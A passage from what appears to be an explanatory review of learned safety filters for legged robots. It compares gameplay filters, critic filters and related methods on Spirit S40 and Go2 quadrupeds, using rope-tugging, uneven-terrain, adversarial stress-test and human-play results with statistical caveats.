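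Passing this check proves safety, but a failure may be a false alarm if the calculated regions are too large. A simulated game instead proves danger when the robot falls, while a win leaves its safety uncertain.

Hsu and colleagues compared several checks on the simulated car. They used 395 starting states from which the learned safety policy could survive the true worst-case disturbance but the task policy alone would fail. The true worst-case disturbance then attacked the car under each filter:

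| Check | Share of runs without failure |
|---|---|
| Critic, threshold of zero | 94% |
| Critic, threshold of 0.05 | 100% |
| Simulated game against the learned adversary | 99% |
| Reachable states under every allowed disturbance | 100% |

The simulated game did almost as well as the check with a guarantee, although it used the avoid-only test, which has no target set. The critic did equally well once the researchers found a suitable threshold. However, the experiment excluded all states from which the safety policy would lose, so every filter started with a workable fallback policy.

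The reachable-state check provides a guarantee, but it also causes more overrides. The gameplay paper reports a fivefold increase. The text of the ISAACS paper doesn't give this figure, but describes the added caution as moderate and shows the override rates only in a graph. On a quadruped, the check would also need a linear approximation of the robot's motion at every step, although this motion changes abruptly whenever a foot hits the ground. A gameplay filter only has to run the simulator forwards.

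### Alternatives to switching

The gameplay filter gives full control to either the task policy or the fallback policy, and the change can be abrupt. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, instead look for the smallest change to the task policy's action that keeps the robot safe. At each step, their filter chooses the action *u* that minimises

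‖u − u_task‖², subject to min over d of Q(x, u, d) ≥ β(V(x))

*Q* is the critic's prediction, *V* is the value of the current state, and β sets how much of that value the robot must keep after one step. If β(*V*) is 0.9*V*, for example, the value may fall by at most a tenth. The permitted drop shrinks as the robot gets closer to danger, so corrections can begin early and stay small. A learned adversary supplies the worst disturbance for each candidate action, so the filter doesn't have to search for it.

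In 50 trials on a simulated Go2 with forces of up to 50 newtons, the robot stayed safe in 100% of trials with this filter, 38% with a switching filter and 16% with no filter. The switching filter alternated so rapidly between its two policies that the robot made little progress. But that filter relied on a learned value and simulated no games, so its 38% is weak evidence of how well a gameplay filter would have done. The test also favoured the new method, because the adversary that attacked the robot was the same one that the new filter used to predict attacks. The proof of safety requires the exact value function, which nobody has for a quadruped. Oh et al. suggest gameplay rollouts as one way to check the learned value function while the robot is running, so a future filter could combine the two methods.

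*Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) changes where the robot puts its feet. Its walking policy takes planned footholds as input, and its filter simulates the plan five footsteps ahead, or about 150 physics simulator steps. If the filter predicts a collision, it tries 512 variations of the plan in each of three rounds and moves towards the ones that score best on safety and walking performance. On a Go2, the filter updated the plan three times a second while the walking policy ran at 50 steps a second.

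Shirwatkar and colleagues criticise filters with learned game-theoretic fallback policies for only switching between policies instead of searching for a better action. Their own filter lets the robot continue towards its goal with slightly different steps, where a gameplay filter would have it settle into a stance. However, it works only with walking policies that accept footholds, and it ran on a high-end graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX 3090. It also assumes that the shape and position of every obstacle are known, and its simulations include no adversary. It therefore solves the different problem of not stepping on or bumping into known objects, and doesn't model disturbances such as a person pulling on a rope.

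The gameplay filter ends the game when the robot reaches the target set, assuming that the stance controller can hold the robot from then on. *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and requires the robot to stay safely in the target set once it has entered. Its method first learns which states in the target set allow the robot to stay in the set safely. It then learns how to reach one of those states without passing through the failure set or through parts of the target set where the robot couldn't stay.

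They tested the idea on a Go2 that had to jump across a 25-centimetre gap, using a task policy that only walked towards the far side. In simulation, a filter that only avoided failure left the robot with its hind legs on the starting side. A reach–avoid filter got the robot across, but the robot failed to land safely. With the new filter, it crouched, jumped, landed and stayed safe, both in simulation and on hardware.

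The failed landing doesn't show that the gameplay filter has the same fault. In the jumping task, the target set was the far side of the gap, which a robot can reach while falling over. The low stances in the gameplay filter's target set are much easier to hold, but the method in *Winning a Won Game* could help identify any that the robot can't hold under a 50-newton push.

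## How well did it work in simulation and on real robots?

Nguyen and colleagues tested the filter on the Spirit S40 in two settings, with the handwritten gait planner controlling its walking. In the tugging test, the robot crossed flat ground while a person pulled on a rope attached to its torso. In the terrain test, it crossed an uneven course with no pulling.

The rope ended in a dynamometer, a force meter that took 1,000 readings a second. The researchers tracked the meter's motion to record the direction of each pull. The meter gave an alert at 40 newtons and another at 50, the ODD's limit, but the person often pulled harder than that.

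The uneven course measured 2 metres by 4 metres, with a 15-degree incline along one edge and two mounds of memory foam, 5 and 15 centimetres high. Training used only flat ground, so the whole course lay outside the ODD. The filter had no camera and the S40 has no contact sensors in its feet, so the filter could detect a mound only through the robot's joints and the tilt and motion of its torso. Its simulated games still used a flat floor.

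Both tests on the physical robot were zero-shot, because the networks had trained only in simulation and the researchers didn't tune them on the robot. The tugging test included some forces above the training limit, and the terrain test added a kind of ground that the training had never included. The researchers didn't tune the critic filter on the robot either, and used the threshold that had worked best in simulation.

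### Results on the Spirit S40

Each controller had ten runs in each test:

| Controller | Safe runs, tugging | Attacks withstood | Attacks withstood, up to about 55 N | Safe runs, uneven ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gameplay filter | 7/10 | 53/56 | 33/35 | 10/10 |
| Critic filter | 4/10 | 22/28 | 10/15 | 5/10 |
| Task policy alone | 0/10 | 6/16 | 1/5 | 5/10 |

An attack is a period of pulling at 10 newtons or more, separated from the next by a pause of at least one second. Counting attacks gives a controller credit for the pulls it withstood before a fall. The gameplay filter faced the most attacks, probably because its robot stayed up longest. The fourth column allows a 10% error around the 50-newton limit.

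Subtracting that column from the one before it shows that the critic filter withstood only 10 of 15 attacks below 55 newtons, even though it withstood 12 of 13 above. This is probably because a fall ends the pull. If the robot topples at 45 newtons, the pull counts as a 45-newton attack, although the person might have gone on to 70 if the robot had stayed up. The figures therefore make every controller look worse than it was against weaker attacks and better against stronger ones.

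The gameplay filter failed in three runs, and the pulling force peaked above the 50-newton limit in all of them. The lowest peak was 52.7 newtons, and two of the three were no higher than about 55 newtons. The robot may still have fallen while the force was within the limit, since the peak could have come at a different point in the run. The critic filter did fail within the limit, in a run where the force never exceeded 40 newtons. The task policy also failed in a run with a peak of 41.4 newtons.

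The critic filter withstood harder pulls in its four safe runs, however, with peak force averaging 73.7 newtons and reaching 80.9. In the gameplay filter's safe runs, peak force averaged 67.5 newtons and never exceeded 70.5. A person with a rope is also a much weaker opponent than the ODD allows for, because they can only pull, always from the same point on the torso, and don't know when in the stride the robot is most vulnerable.

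### The cost in speed

On the uneven ground, the robot's average time to reach the goal was 41.2 with the gameplay filter, 33.5 with the critic filter and 16.4 with the task policy alone. The paper gives no unit, but the times are presumably in seconds, which would mean the filtered robot covered about 10 centimetres a second on a 4-metre course. The averages include only successful runs, so the task policy's figure comes from the five runs in which the robot didn't fall, and the critic filter's figure leaves out one run in which the robot stayed safe but never reached the goal.

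The gameplay filter intervened 19% of the time on this course. If these interventions had only paused the robot, the walk would have taken about 20 seconds, but it took 41. Something else must have caused the rest of the delay. Perhaps the robot needed time to resume its gait after dropping into a low stance, or the safety policy moved it away from the goal.

When the robot was tugged, the two filters took almost the same time to finish (26.3 and 26.8), although the gameplay filter intervened more often, 17% of the time compared with 10% for the other filter. The task policy never finished, so there is no time to compare.

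### What ten runs can show

Under tugging, the gameplay filter kept the robot safe in seven of ten runs and the critic filter in four. Rates from so few runs are very uncertain. *HAF-VLA* (2026), a paper on controlling humanoid robots, reports a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 60% for three successes in ten physical runs. Seven successes mean three failures, so the gameplay filter's interval is the mirror image, 40% to 89%. The same method gives 17% to 69% for the critic filter.

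Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if two controllers were equally safe:

| Comparison | Safe runs | Probability of such a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Gameplay filter and task policy, tugging | 7 and 0 | 0.3% |
| Gameplay filter and critic filter, tugging | 7 and 4 | 37% |
| Gameplay filter and critic filter, uneven ground | 10 and 5 | 3% |
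| Gameplay filter and task policy, uneven ground | 10 and 5 | 3% |

The filter almost certainly helped the robot withstand tugging. Its advantage on the uneven ground is hard to attribute to chance, though 3% is not overwhelming evidence when there are several comparisons. The tugging runs don't show that it is better than the critic filter. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials of each policy. Distinguishing 40% from 70% would take about 42 runs of each filter by the same calculation.

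Comparing the 100 attacks doesn't get around the small number of runs, because attacks in the same run are not independent and the strength of each one depended partly on how long the robot stayed up. *Physical AI* warns that even separate robot trials may be correlated if they share a set-up or an operator. Nguyen and colleagues caution that they couldn't reproduce exactly the same conditions for each controller. This matters most in the tugging test, where a slightly different pull could change the outcome of a run. The foam mounds and the incline were at least the same for every controller.

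### Results on the Unitree Go2

The researchers also tried the filter on the Go2. The robot stayed safe in 8 of 10 runs with the gameplay filter, 7 of 10 with the manufacturer's controller, and 0 of 10 with the task policy alone.

The difference between 8 and 7 safe runs could easily be chance. Two identical controllers that each stayed safe 75% of the time would differ by at least one run in about four out of five such experiments. The gap between 8 and 0 would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. So the filter made a gait planner that fell every time roughly as safe as Unitree's built-in controller, within the wide margin of error that ten runs allow. This is useful to an engineer who wants to run an untested walking policy, but these results give no reason to prefer the filter to the built-in controller if the Go2 only needs to walk.

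### A stress test with specially trained adversaries

In simulation, the researchers could replace the person with a much more capable attacker. For each controller, they trained a new adversary solely to make that controller fail, which they call a bespoke ultimate stress test. This works on a filter because the filter's output depends only on the robot's current state, so the robot and its filter form one fixed system whose weaknesses the adversary can learn.

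They then played every controller against every adversary, and against random forces. The force limit was the same 50 newtons as in training. These are the shares of games in which the robot stayed safe, from tests of 1,000 games:

| Controller | Adversary trained on safety policy | Adversary trained on task policy | Adversary trained on gameplay filter | Adversary trained on critic filter | Random forces | Random forces, extreme values |
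|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned safety policy alone | 37% | 38% | 17% | 44% | 88% | 85% |
| Gameplay filter | 42% | 35% | 3% | 45% | 84% | 89% |
| Critic filter | 37% | 34% | 10% | 44% | 86% | 86% |
| Task policy alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 3% |

The gameplay filter stayed safe in only 3% of games against the adversary trained specifically for it. The critic filter stayed safe in 44% of games against its own adversary, and the learned safety policy in 37% against its own.

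Nguyen and colleagues explain the 3% as a side effect of the filter's strength. Because the filter is hard to beat, an adversary that trains against it has to become very good, and it then does more damage to every other controller too. The table supports part of this explanation, since the adversary trained on the gameplay filter is the most damaging one for all three learned schemes and reduces the critic filter from 44% to 10%. The critic filter's own adversary had evidently missed much better attacks, so 44% greatly overstates that filter's worst-case performance.

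But a generally strong adversary would not explain why the gameplay filter does worse against it than the others do. Against this adversary, the safety policy alone stayed safe in 17% of games, the critic filter in 10% and the gameplay filter in 3%. With 1,000 games, these gaps are too large to be sampling error. The adversary trained against the gameplay filter, and adversaries do best against the opponent they trained on. Equally thorough training against the other two might have brought them down to 3% as well. Until someone finds attacks that do this, the gameplay filter has the lowest known worst-case score of the three. That score matters to researchers who argue that safety should mean withstanding the worst case.

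A filter could plausibly do worse than its own safety policy because it lets the task policy keep walking until a simulated game goes badly, so the robot is often in mid-stride and closer to danger when the safety policy takes over. When the safety policy runs alone, it doesn't have to walk anywhere and can move toward a stable stance from the start. An adversary trained against the filter can also learn to push the robot in ways the simulated games don't predict.

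The 42% in the first column is also troubling. The adversary trained on the safety policy appears to be the one used in the filter's simulated games. If so, the filter's simulations had the right attacker and the right physics, and the robot still fell in 58% of games. Some games may have started in states from which the fallback policy couldn't save the robot. The adversary may also have been able to topple the robot after it reached the target set, where a simulated game stops and counts as a win. The published rates don't separate these causes.

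Under random forces, the gameplay filter stayed safe in 84% to 89% of games, and the other two learned schemes did about as well. Tests with random forces alone would have made all three seem fairly safe and would not have revealed the attacks that defeat them.

A trained adversary still gives only an upper limit on worst-case safety, because a stronger one may exist. On a small enough system, researchers can compute the worst attack instead, as Oh and colleagues did for a pendulum with two state variables. They calculated the most damaging disturbance against each of three filters and started 20 runs per filter near the edge of its safe set, and no run failed. Their quadruped test was less demanding than the bespoke test, because no controller faced an adversary trained specifically against it.

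### Playing against a person

The gameplay filter's tests used a task policy trained without the filter. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead trained the task policy with a filter switched on. Hsu was not involved, but Nguyen was one of the senior authors. Their Go2 robot played a touchdown game in which an attacker tries to reach a line before time runs out and a defender tries to stop it. The robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

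Their filter is related to the gameplay filter but simulates no games while the robot plays. They trained it with MAGICS, using an opposing player as the adversary instead of a force on the torso. Like the filter of Oh and colleagues, it looks for the smallest change to the proposed action that the critic accepts, and the safety policy takes over if it finds none. This method is fast enough to run 50 times a second on the robot's own computer, but it makes the filter only as reliable as its critic.

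In the physical games, a person played against the robot ten times in each role. Wu and colleagues compared their method with four others that train a single policy to be both safe and competitive:

| Training method | Touchdowns as attacker | Safe runs as attacker | Line held as defender | Safe runs as defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter in training and in play | 7/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 | 9/10 |
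| Training game ends at a violation | 5/10 | 6/10 | 6/10 | 8/10 |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 3/10 | 3/10 | 4/10 | 5/10 |
| Limit on expected violations | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 10/10 |
| Adaptive penalty for violations | 2/10 | 2/10 | 1/10 | 6/10 |

The filtered robot scored highest in every column except the last, where a robot that crossed the field without ever challenging the person did best. The gap between the filtered robot and the next best method is too small to mean much with ten runs. The filtered robot did not face an easier opponent, though. When the robot attacked, the person's peak speed averaged 2.14 metres a second, compared with 1.86 against the next best method, and their peak acceleration was nearly twice as high.

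Unlike the rope tests, these games put the robot against a human defender who reacts to it and looks for its mistakes, so the danger depends on what the robot does. The robot also has to win, and an overly cautious filter would prevent that. But the defender was not trying to knock the robot over by force, so the games don't show how well either filter handles a pull.

The simulations provide stronger evidence on training with the filter, because each method played 31,200 games. Wu and colleagues also applied the same filter to the four finished policies only during play. In a version of the game where both robots try to score, safe rates rose by up to 22.4 percentage points, while win rates changed by no more than 7.4 points. Results were worse in the attack-and-defence version. For the policy whose training games had ended at each violation, the filter cut the win rate from 68.1% to 46.0%,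 and the safe rate stayed at about 69%. The policy that had trained with the filter won 77.5% of its games and stayed safe in 87.9%.

Wu and colleagues' explanation is that a policy trained without the filter keeps proposing unsafe actions, and the constant corrections make it play worse. The S40 may have slowed down on the foam mounds for the same reason, since its gait planner didn't account for the filter either. If so, an engineer could recover some of the lost speed by training a walking policy with the gameplay filter running, but would then need to retrain for each new task, which the filter was meant to avoid. We can't tell from the games against the person how much the filter itself contributed, because the four other policies played without it.
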